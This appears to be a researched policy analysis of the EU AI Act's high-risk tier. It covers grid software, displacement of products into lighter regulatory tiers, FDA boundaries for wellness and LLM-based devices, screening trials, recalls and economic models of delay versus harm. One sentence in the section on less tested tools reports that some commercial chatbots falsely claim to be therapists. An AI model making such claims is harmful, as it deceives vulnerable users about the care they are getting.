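Annex III covers AI in infrastructure only when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure, such as large data centres. The preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure itself, such as those that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in a data centre. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so software that detects hackers in a power company's network is outside the tier, however much damage it prevents.

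Predictive maintenance software learns which vibrations or temperatures come before a breakdown, so that a technician can replace a part in time. Researchers at the appliedAI Institute for Europe thought it might be lower-risk in factory machinery but high-risk in critical infrastructure such as a wind turbine, even if the software worked the same way.

Lawmakers have narrowed the safety component test, so the tier of the turbine's software would probably depend on what the operator relies on it to do. If it only helps plan service visits so that a worn bearing doesn't interrupt production, its purpose is efficiency, and a wrong prediction would normally cost money. If the operator relies on it to stop the turbine before a blade breaks off, it protects people and is probably high-risk. The case for lighter treatment would be stronger if a separate mechanism shut the turbine down in an emergency.

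### Where AI could help power grids

*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates what several existing applications could do for electricity networks if operators adopted them widely. The agency didn't sort them by the AI Act's tiers, but the Act's test shows roughly where each belongs.

| Application | Estimated benefit | Likely tier in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults on the grid | Outages 30–50% shorter | Outside the high-risk tier if it only directs repair crews; high-risk if it is meant to make a dangerous line safe |
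| Calculating how much power a line can carry | Up to 175 gigawatts of extra transmission capacity worldwide | Uncertain |
| Forecasting wind and solar output | Less wasted renewable power | Usually outside |

The middle row is the hardest to classify and may be the most valuable. A power line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags towards trees or buildings. Operators have traditionally set a fixed, cautious limit, although a line can carry more on a cold, windy day. Sensors and AI can estimate the real limit hour by hour, so the operator can move more power without building new lines.

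This software is meant to use the line more efficiently, a purpose that on its own would keep it out of the tier, but an estimate that is much too high could start a fire. Whether the software falls in the tier may depend on whether other equipment would reduce the current in time. Network operators would benefit from a worked example in the Commission's final guidelines, since a large part of AI's value to the grid could depend on how this software is classified.

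Wind forecasting is an easier case. A poor forecast can force the grid operator to buy expensive power at short notice, but the operator keeps reserves for such errors, and the forecast doesn't itself protect anyone.

Network companies also have to comply with the EU's 2022 directives on the cybersecurity and resilience of critical services and with detailed technical codes for running the grid. These laws apply whichever tier the AI is in. The AI Act should add little cost for a large network company.

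The way regulators pay network companies may be a more serious obstacle. In many countries, a grid operator earns a regulated return on the money it invests in equipment. If that return is 6%, a new €100 million line would earn the operator €6 million a year, while €5 million of sensors and software that made the line unnecessary would earn €300,000. Customers would be much better off with the software, but the operator would give up €5.7 million a year. That annual loss is 19 times a one-time compliance cost of €300,000. Some regulators now also reward operators for savings, which weakens this effect.

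The International Energy Agency says that poor access to data and a shortage of skilled staff also slow adoption. In Germany, at least, few start-ups seem to be working on the problem. Of the 369 that the appliedAI Institute for Europe could assign to an industry, 17 were in energy or electricity supply and 66 were in health. The Act could be one reason investors prefer other fields, but slow purchasing by utilities would produce the same pattern.

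### How much of the value the tier reaches

No study divides the value of AI in these areas by risk tier, so the shares below are judgements based on what the Act covers and what the applications do. Each share is the portion of value that comes from applications subject to high-risk duties. The duties would destroy far less value than that.

| Area | In the high-risk tier with direct duties | Outside it, or covered only through other law | Share of AI's value that the direct duties reach | What else holds AI back |
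|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Safety-related traffic control; rating of individual drivers | Driving software, under vehicle law | Very small | Type approval, limits on numbers, national permits |
| Credit | Scoring of consumers | Fraud detection, capital calculations, scoring of companies | Most of the value in consumer lending, but much less of the value in banking as a whole | Data protection law, sparse credit histories, approval of banks' models |
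| Infrastructure | Components that protect people or the network | Forecasting, cybersecurity, most maintenance planning | Probably a minority, but much larger if software that sets the limits of power lines counts | Operators' incentives, access to data, shortage of skills |

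## Testing whether innovation shifts into lighter tiers

A company can avoid the duties of a heavy tier by not selling products in that tier. When the rules cause investment or products to shift into lighter tiers, economists call the shift displacement. It is hard to prove that the rules caused a shift, because a market can move towards low-risk uses for many other reasons.

### Four responses to a heavy tier

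Take a start-up with software that judges from a phone photo whether a mole might be cancerous. In the EU this is a medical device that needs a notified body, so from August 2028 it would also be high-risk under the AI Act. The founders could:

- build a different product, such as software that books appointments with dermatologists;
- keep the software but sell it as a photo diary for people who like to keep an eye on their skin;
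- launch in another country and come to the EU later, or never;
- give up.

The booking software and the photo diary both count as displacement, but their safety risks are very different. Booking software can't miss a cancer, whereas people may use the diary for the purpose the founders first had in mind, even though no one has checked that it works for that purpose.

| Response | Data that would reveal it | What else could produce the pattern |
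|---|---|---|
| Different product | Launches by tier before and after the rule | A new technology that happens to suit low-risk uses |
| Lighter intended purpose | Many products just outside the boundary; descriptions that change while the software stays the same | Firms dropping exaggerated claims; real demand for simpler products |
| Launch abroad first | Order of launches by country | Bigger markets, higher prices or richer investors abroad |
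| Giving up | Abandoned projects and lapsed certificates | Technology that didn't work; lack of money |

A comparison with a similar country that lacks the rule eliminates some of these alternatives. Suppose that after a rule takes effect, yearly launches fall from 100 to 80 in a heavy tier and rise from 200 to 260 in a lighter one. In the country without the rule, launches of the same two kinds of product go from 100 to 95 and from 200 to 250. The rule then seems to have removed 15 products from the heavy tier and added 10 to the lighter one. Perhaps 10 moved, and firms delayed, exported or dropped the other 5. Without the comparison, it would look as if 20 had moved.

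The AI Act will be awkward to study this way. Firms have known roughly what was coming since 2021, so the years before the rules apply are not a clean baseline. The exemption for products already on the market also gives providers a reason to hurry launches before December 2027. Launches would then rise before the deadline and fall after it, even if no firm changed its plans by more than a few months.

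Clustering just below a boundary is easiest to see when the boundary is a number. If relief stopped at 750 employees, an unusually large number of companies with 740 would stand out. The boundaries between tiers are defined in words, so a researcher has to compare what a product does with what its maker says it is for. The EU's public database should help, because providers that claim the exception for minor tasks must register too.

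### Where wellness ends and medicine begins

The United States has recently moved one of these boundaries. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wearable health tracker, for marketing a blood pressure feature without clearance. National Law Review notes that the agency cited the company's references to "medical grade" insights. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the FDA also objected to the feature itself, holding that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Calling the feature a wellness tool therefore couldn't exempt it from clearance.

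The agency dropped that view six months later. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January, replaced a 2019 version. A non-invasive product may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without FDA review if its maker offers the readings only for wellness. The maker may not claim that the product diagnoses or treats anything, prompt a specific medical action or present the product as a substitute for an authorised device. *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by the law firm Covington, gives the example of a wearable that shows how meals affect blood glucose, which can qualify if the maker warns people with diabetes not to use it.

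A wearable's sensor and software could be identical to those in a medical device, so wearables are the obvious place to start looking for relabelled products.

On the same day, the FDA also relaxed its policy on clinical decision support, software that gives doctors recommendations about a patient. Congress had exempted some of this software from device law, and the FDA now also applies "enforcement discretion" to some that doesn't strictly qualify, so it could demand a review but chooses not to. In an example from Gonzalez and Newberger, a program can be sold without review if it estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It needs review before sale if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or relies on genetic data whose relevance hasn't been established.

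The guidance doesn't say how far ahead a program must predict to avoid review. A company that can predict both near-term and distant events could sell only the long-range forecast, which would change the product itself and not just its label. Patients at risk of an imminent heart attack would lose the warning, but they would also avoid false reassurance from unreviewed software.

The FDA's January 2026 changes could make a good natural experiment. The agency issued both documents without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes this large, so companies had less chance to adjust in advance. If the old boundary had been holding products back, launches of blood pressure wearables should have jumped while launches of devices for which the policy didn't change stayed on trend. If firms then stopped seeking clearance for products they would once have submitted,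 applications for similar functions should have fallen. A researcher would have to find launches of wellness products through app stores and company announcements, because the FDA keeps no list of products it doesn't review.

The old boundary also seems to have affected companies unevenly. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, smaller and more cautious companies would ask the FDA about a feature much like one that a large technology company already sold, and the FDA would tell them theirs was a medical device. Companies that didn't ask could just sell their features. A count of cleared devices wouldn't show this difference.

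### Has the FDA authorised a device based on a language model?

The gap between regulated and unregulated products is widest for generative AI. In an article written after August 2026, the trade news site MedTech Dive quotes a US health department spokesperson as saying that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Some are being developed. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, is about software that drafts radiology reports. The designation is for promising devices still in development and doesn't allow them to be sold.

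By contrast, UpDoc announced on 25 June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it calls the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc's insulin software mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Innolitics, a consultancy, found in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the clearance described in that summary dates from 23 December 2025, but couldn't tell whether the June announcement referred to it or to a newer one.

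Both accounts could be accurate if the FDA doesn't count software as generative when the language model only handles the conversation with the patient. In UpDoc's product, the doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it. The patient reports blood glucose and symptoms by voice or text, and fixed code calculates the next dose. A language model used this way can't invent a dose, though it might record the wrong glucose reading.

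Innolitics advises other developers to copy this design unless they are willing to take the De Novo route, the FDA's procedure for new kinds of device with no equivalent on sale. Here a regulatory boundary clearly shaped a product. The result may be good, because fixed code is much easier to test than a model's free-form advice. Clearance wasn't slow either, since the FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, without a clinical study.

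### Did the rules push activity there?

Meanwhile, people take health questions to general chatbots instead. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. In a study cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for their mental health. The FDA has little interest in policing such use. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, said of tools that simply provide information, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

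Some people close to the market blame the rules, or at least the lack of clear ones. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies concentrate on administrative software until the agency explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". This matches Stern's finding that pioneers wait longest. But a lawyer who works on device approval mostly meets companies that worry about it, so her account may not represent the whole market.

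Her account is also more about uncertainty than heavy duties. The FDA began to address that uncertainty on 18 August 2026, when it asked for comments on how to assess generative devices before and after sale (FDA, 2026). If companies start applying once there is firm guidance, with the duties unchanged, unclear instructions were the main obstacle. Elad Walach, who runs the radiology AI company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that such guidance would be helpful but not critical.

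A note-taking assistant would probably sell well even if device law didn't exist. It saves time for doctors in every specialty from the first day, and the doctor who was in the room can spot an error. A scan reader serves one kind of specialist, needs images with confirmed diagnoses for training, and can expose its maker to a lawsuit if it misses a tumour.

Stricter rules shift innovation into a lighter tier only where the choice between products was already close. Suppose a European start-up expects to make €10 million over five years from a note-taker, and €4 million from a scan reader before paying for certification. Abolishing the MDR product certificate, which costs an average of €386,000, would still leave the note-taker far ahead. But if the scan reader would make €10.2 million before certification, the certificate would reduce that to about €9.8 million, and the start-up would make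 more from the note-taker.

General chatbots are an even weaker example of displacement. OpenAI built ChatGPT to answer nearly any question, without giving up a diagnostic device to do so, and people asked it about their symptoms. The rules may have left those people without a tested alternative, but that would be displacement of users, not inventors. To measure it, a researcher would have to ask chatbot users what they would otherwise have done. Many would probably say they would have searched the web.

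Dexcom's products show how close the lighter and heavier tiers can be. Its glucose sensors are regulated devices, but in 2024 it added a generative AI feature that the company said needed no submission to the FDA before launch. The feature turns users' readings into personal wellness tips. Only Dexcom knows whether it would have offered medical advice under lighter rules.

### What German start-ups do with generative AI

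The appliedAI Institute for Europe also looked separately at the generative AI companies in its sample of German start-ups.

| Tier of riskiest use | Generative AI firms | Share | Share of all classified firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 14 | 12.6% | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 66 | 59.5% | 26.3% |
| Low risk | 31 | 27.9% | 48.3% |

The total includes the generative firms, so it is better to compare them with the other firms. If all 111 are among the 559 firms that the institute could classify, the other 448 include 128 high-risk firms, or 28.6%. The gap of 16 percentage points between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size.

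This is what we would expect if founders were steering a new technology away from the high-risk tier. But the sample comes from a 2024 list of start-ups, more than three years before the high-risk duties apply. Founders may have acted early, since the proposal was public before most of them had heard of generative AI. A simpler explanation is that generative models produce text and images, which marketing and customer service departments want to buy, while scoring borrowers and reading scans are mostly done with other kinds of AI. A matching sample of American start-ups would help to test this explanation. If about one in eight American generative AI start-ups also had a high-risk use, the technology would explain most of the gap.

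The gap could also mislead anyone who tracks the high-risk share over time. Generative firms make up 20% of the classified sample but nearly a third of German AI start-ups in the institute's newer survey. If both groups kept their present high-risk rates, that growth alone would lower the overall share from 25.4% to about 23%, even though no founder had reacted to the Act.

Better evidence would come from comparing investment in each tier before and after the Act, in Europe and elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published such a study, and the institute's funding data are too old to stand in for one.

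### Data protection law and a test on managers

Researchers know more about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the law, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market with and without the law, they estimate that it lowers the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

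These effects are very large, and they mostly reflect developers giving up. The law covered nearly every app that handled Europeans' personal data, so developers had no lighter tier to move to unless they stopped collecting the data. It also meant that the researchers had no large group of similar, exempt apps for comparison and had to rely heavily on timing. Anything else that reduced the number of apps in the store in the same months, such as a clean-up by Google, could inflate the estimate.

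*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States before and after the law. Relative to American companies, European ones closed 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

A relative figure like this overstates Europe's loss if some of the money moved to America. Suppose each side had 100 deals and investors moved eight of them from Europe to America. Europe would have lost 8% of its deals, but with 92 against America's 108, it would appear 15% behind. Investors worry about such moves under the AI Act too. A study that compares only Europe and America can't distinguish a company that moved abroad from one that never existed.

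An experiment avoids the problem of finding a comparison group. For *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022), Lee and three co-authors randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI rules, then asked about their plans. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency. They also intended to adopt less AI, and to spend more on AI strategy and less on training staff or buying software.

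The researchers assigned the information at random, so it must have caused the difference in the managers' answers. But the managers answered an online survey minutes after reading about a new law, and they may have been more cautious then than they would be with a budget to spend. They were also mostly thinking about using AI in their own business, while the Act puts most of its duties on the companies that develop AI. The experiment measured how much AI they would adopt, so it can't show whether they would have swapped a high-risk use for a low-risk one.

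Rogers found no fall in patents on similar devices, which is weak evidence against large shifts between neighbouring products. But a software team can turn a scan reader into a report writer much more easily than a surgeon who invents devices can switch from hips to stents.

### When people rely on the less tested tool

Displacement does harm when people use the more lightly regulated product for the same purpose as the more heavily regulated one. Suppose 600 people with an early skin cancer would have used a certified app that recognises 90% of such cancers, but the rules keep it off the market. Instead, 400 of them use a photo diary that recognises 70%, and 200 do nothing. The certified app would have found 540 cancers and the diary finds 280, so the rules lead to 260 more missed cancers.

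Without the diary, though, nobody would have found any of these cancers, so the unregulated tool reduces the loss in this example. But it does harm when it draws people away from something better. If 300 of the 400 would otherwise have gone to a doctor who catches 95% of cancers, the doctor would have found 285, while the diary finds 210. Whether a lightly regulated tool helps or hurts therefore depends largely on what its users would have done without it.

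The boundary can make a product less safe. Under the new US guidance, a wellness tracker may suggest that a user see a health professional but may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure could dismiss a suggestion they would have followed if the tracker had given a reason.

In mental health, less tested chatbots are already in wide use. At a 2025 FDA advisory committee meeting, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A regulated alternative is only beginning to appear. Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies gather data from real use without first getting authorisation to sell their products.

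Regulated tools aren't always well tested. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. To get clearance, UpDoc still had to document its software testing, hazard analysis and cybersecurity, show that patients could operate the app safely, and agree to limits on future changes. But if few authorised devices have proof that patients do better, someone who picks an unregulated tool may lose less safety than the legal difference suggests.

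The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would give developers less reason to keep their products outside regulation. According to Covington (2026), the FDA's discussion paper also ties risk to how strongly software directs the user towards an action and how bad an error would be. A chatbot that tells someone to skip an insulin dose would score high on both, but general chatbots remain outside the FDA's remit.

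## Weighing delay and cost against the harm prevented

The critics' third claim is that the burden of the high-risk rules exceeds the harm they prevent. The rules prevent harm when they keep a faulty product off the market, but they also cause harm when they delay a good one by a year, because people go without it. A fair comparison has to include both effects, along with the compliance costs.

### The price of a year's delay in breast screening

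Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on the harm a delay can do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two screening methods. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard practice. In the other group, AI helped to detect cancers and sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two. The researchers counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

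Screening found 80.5% of all known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. If a rule delays such a system, the loss is roughly

women screened per year × cancers per woman × gain in detection × years of delay

The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. These were the 26.2% that screening missed, so the total was about 6.7 per 1,000. In a country that screens a million women a year, a one-year delay then means

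1,000,000 × 0.0067 × 0.067 × 1 ≈ 450

fewer cancers found at screening. At the AI group's rate of 7.9 cancers per 1,000, the answer is about 530. The estimate is also imprecise, because the trial's margins of error would allow anything from about 40 to 860 at the control group's rate.

The formula assumes that AI finds a larger share of a fixed number of cancers. But the AI group had more known cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups nearly alike. Comparing the groups directly gives quite different figures:

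| Effect of a year's delay | Per million women |
|---|---|
| Fewer cancers found at screening, comparing the groups directly | 1,440 |
| Fewer cancers found at screening, from the formula | 450–530 |
| More interval cancers | 210 (not statistically significant) |

Apart from chance, the most likely reason for the gap between 1,440 and 210 is that AI found cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected for more than two years. Later screening would have caught some of these while they were still treatable, and others might never have caused harm.

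The analysis didn't measure deaths. A woman whose cancer is missed at one screening is usually diagnosed later, and many such cancers are still curable. If finding a cancer at screening rather than later saves one life in 20, the delay would lead to about 10 deaths if there were 210 such cancers, and about 70 if there were 1,440.

The same method works for driverless cars if we count miles driven instead of women, and crashes avoided per mile instead of cancers. Waymo's record provides the figures.

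### Without the trial, nobody would know the price

This estimate is awkward for both sides because it comes from a large trial before widespread use, the kind of evidence strict rules require. Before the trial, a health service could not have known whether waiting would cause more deaths or prevent them.

Other studies of AI in breast screening give more mixed results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on an AI system at five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests instead of 5.5%, which is five or six extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

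In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. AI support reduced the share of cancers they found from 81% to 75% and raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%. In ordinary screening, radiologists reading the same images had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. They evidently behaved differently when they knew cancer was common. A regulator that relied on this artificial test might have rejected software that does well in practice, so the realism of a test can matter as much as its size.

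The last woman joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. A country that waited those three years to start using AI would have found about 1,350 fewer cancers at screening, or 450 a year. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it was good evidence that AI had not made screening worse. A health service could reasonably have started using the software after the interim analysis and let the trial continue.

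### Recalls of AI devices

The harm that rules prevent is harder to count. The easiest measure to obtain is recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). More than half of the recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

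Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. Another explanation is that listed companies sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault.

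A newer study weakens the evidence for the link with validation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

Much of the difference may come from the kind of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of stand-alone programs. Once Ren and colleagues accounted for such features, devices with no information about a study had a recall rate 39% higher than devices with such information, though the true rate could be anywhere from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a model for predicting recalls, the number of patients in clinical trials was the best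 predictor, but the model reuses the data of Lee and colleagues and so adds little independent support.

Even on the uncorrected figures, a blanket study requirement seems likely to cause a long delay for each recall it prevents. There were 218 devices without a study. If requiring one had reduced their recall rate from 7.8% to 2.6%, it would have prevented about 11 recalls. If each study had taken a year, the requirement would have added 218 device-years of delay, or roughly 19 for each recall prevented. That much delay could be justified to prevent a recall that involves thousands of wrong diagnoses, but not one that corrects a slow display.

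Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A recall may follow a fault that hurt nobody, and a program that misses tumours may never be recalled. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may have sepsis. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Hospitals would find a failure like that only by comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients.

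### When the average hides a loss

An average gain can also hide worse results for some patients. Suppose new scan-reading software finds 8 percentage points more cancers in 90% of women and 5 points fewer in the other 10%. The average gain is 6.7 points, the same as in the Swedish trial. Among 6,700 cancers, the software would find about 480 more in the larger group and miss about 34 more in the smaller one. Delaying the software so its maker can fix the fault would help the smaller group but hurt the larger one.

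The gain in the Swedish results held across the ages and levels of breast density the researchers compared. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, detection rose from 60% to 71.1% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A country whose population differs a lot from Sweden's would still want its own comparison.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only nine of the 34 registered trials linked to the FDA's authorised AI devices reported results for any subgroup. Three of the nine reported results by race or ethnicity, and none did so by language. A quarter of the 34 trials had fewer than 100 participants, too few to learn much about any minority among them. The AI Act's duty to check data for bias therefore targets a real gap, though it requires far less than a trial.

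### How long a product must last for a rule to pay

Delay, cost and harm can go into one calculation. Suppose a hypothetical AI product yields €100 million of benefits a year and causes €30 million of harm. A rule halves the harm, but it costs €2 million once and €0.5 million a year, and it delays the launch by a year. The product's end date is fixed, perhaps because a better technology will replace it.

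In the lost year, society forgoes €70 million of net benefit, and the firm pays the €2 million. In each later year, the rule prevents €15 million of harm at a cost of €0.5 million, a gain of €14.5 million. It takes 72 ÷ 14.5, or about five years of sales, to make up the loss. Adding the lost year, the rule pays only if the product would otherwise have sold for more than about six years. In general, the break-even life is

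*T* = *D* + (*F* + *D* × *N*) / (*P* − *A*)

where *D* is the delay in years, *F* the one-off cost, *N* the yearly benefit minus harm without the rule, *P* the harm prevented each year and *A* the yearly cost. If *A* is at least as large as *P*, the rule never pays.

The table also shows a small product that produces €1 million of benefits and €0.3 million of harm a year. Its compliance costs are a one-time €0.3 million plus €0.07 million a year, in line with the earlier estimates for a small firm starting from nothing.

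| Case | Break-even life, €100m product | Break-even life, €1m product |
|---|---|---|
| Rule as described | 6.0 years | 13.5 years |
| No compliance costs | 5.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Half the delay | 3.1 years | 8.6 years |
| No delay | 7 weeks | 3.8 years |
| Rule prevents a quarter of the harm, not half | 11.3 years | 201 years |
| A third of the original harm | 21.4 years | Never |

For the large product, halving the delay nearly halves the break-even life, while abolishing all the paperwork barely changes it. For the small product, compliance costs matter about as much as delay, and halving either cuts the break-even life to between eight and nine years. Simplifying documents will therefore mostly help niche products, while shortening queues will help both.

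The last two rows matter at least as much. A heavy tier makes sense for uses that do a lot of harm the rule can prevent, but much less sense for a listed use that does little harm in practice. Nobody yet knows what share of harm the AI Act's duties will prevent, and that share affects the answer more than any published cost estimate.

Assuming a fixed end date favours the critics. If the product instead sold for the same number of years, starting a year later, society would get the same benefits a year late. If benefits that come a year later are valued at 3% less, the rule for the large product would be worthwhile after about two months of sales, and the rule for the small one after about five years. AI models improve quickly, so a particular version probably has a short life. But if the rule also delays the technology that will replace the product, the end date will be later too. The truth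 probably lies between the two assumptions. Under either one, later sales do not help patients who needed the product during the year of delay.

### When theory favours waiting

Economists have built formal models of when to hold back a risky technology. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether a mistake can be undone and how people learn about harm.

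Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that can raise growth in every sector but may turn out to be disastrous. A sector should adopt it once the yearly gain exceeds

chance that the disaster arrives this year × chance that the sector cannot switch back × loss from being stuck

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, which is about a 5% chance each year, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The chance that a sector faces a disaster in the first year and cannot switch back is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous, and after 20 such years the probability falls from 20% to about 8%. Adoption should therefore start slowly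 and speed up.

They also assume that more capable technology does more damage if things go wrong. So when the potential damage is large, faster progress calls for slower adoption. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

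Acemoglu and Lensman give the AI Act some support. They show that temporarily barring a new technology from the sectors with the most potential for harm can work better than leaving the choice to firms. They write that their results "provide a foundation for this regulatory approach", though they want the rules to change as society learns more.

That support depends on two assumptions. The first is that a sector may be unable to switch back after adopting the technology. If every sector could, each should adopt it as soon as it was better than the old one. A hospital can stop using a scan reader in a day, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's example of something hard to undo is the spread of chatbots in secondary schools. The second assumption is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. If it learns mainly from use, keeping a product off the market delays the evidence as well as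 the benefits.

### When theory favours testing or monitoring

Learning from use is central to the work of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whose conclusions have changed. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that requiring testing and making developers liable for harm came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap. In the 2026 version, the best policy has two stages. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of users and then decides whether to approve the system or withdraw it. They compare this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model.

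In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, liability alone works if developers and society agree about the risks. It fails if developers can't afford the damages, or if they are too optimistic and so expect to pay less than they will. The two-stage policy works even when the regulator can't tell what developers believe, but only if a release can be reversed. The model also uses society's estimate of the risk to judge every outcome, so if regulators are too fearful, blocking a good product will count as a success.

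They draw the line by weighing benefits against harm and asking how much a test could reveal, while the AI Act sorts mainly by intended purpose. The Act therefore puts a well-understood credit model and a completely new one in the same tier, although testing the new one would teach much more. Their approach fits the evidence from coronary stents, where more testing was worth the wait only if products varied a lot in quality.

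Henry and colleagues ask how much to rely on approval before launch, withdrawal afterwards and liability. In their model, the firm decides how long to experiment before launch and pays for the experiments, while evidence continues to arrive after launch at no direct cost. Without regulation or liability, the firm would launch immediately and never withdraw, because it doesn't bear the harm.

The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on how much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the firm. When that share is small, firms experiment with too many doubtful products, and liability discourages this. When it is large, firms give up on too many good products, so the regulator should approve more readily, be slower to withdraw approval, and remove liability.

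Of the models, this one helps the critics most. It implies that software which prevents cancers or crashes should face a lower bar than software whose benefits go mostly to its buyer, and the AI Act makes no such distinction. But the argument assumes that regulators learn about problems after launch, and doctors learned hardly anything about stents from ordinary use.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, consider whether firms or regulators should look for harm. In their model, a firm can investigate before launch, but that takes staff and money away from making the product work. The regulator can investigate only afterwards. Whichever can investigate more cheaply should take the lead, and more of the work should shift to the regulator as the product's social value rises, because society then loses more if the invention fails. They also find that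 the fines and bans that make a regulator act efficiently leave firms with no reason to look for harm themselves. The model mainly concerns products that are hard to change once a fault appears, such as asbestos, so it fits software less well.

### Shorter waits with the same tests

If delay is the largest cost for products with big markets, the best reforms shorten the wait but keep the tests.

One way to reduce delay is to agree on updates in advance. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each new version must pass. The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the original one. Without such a plan, scan-reading software updated every three months would nearly always be one version behind if each review took 85 days, as UpDoc's did. A plan can't cover a new medical purpose or a fault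 that nobody foresaw. It should set minimum results for separate groups of patients, because an update could otherwise raise average performance while making the software worse for some groups. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of devices with and without these plans, so the time saved and the effect on safety are unknown.

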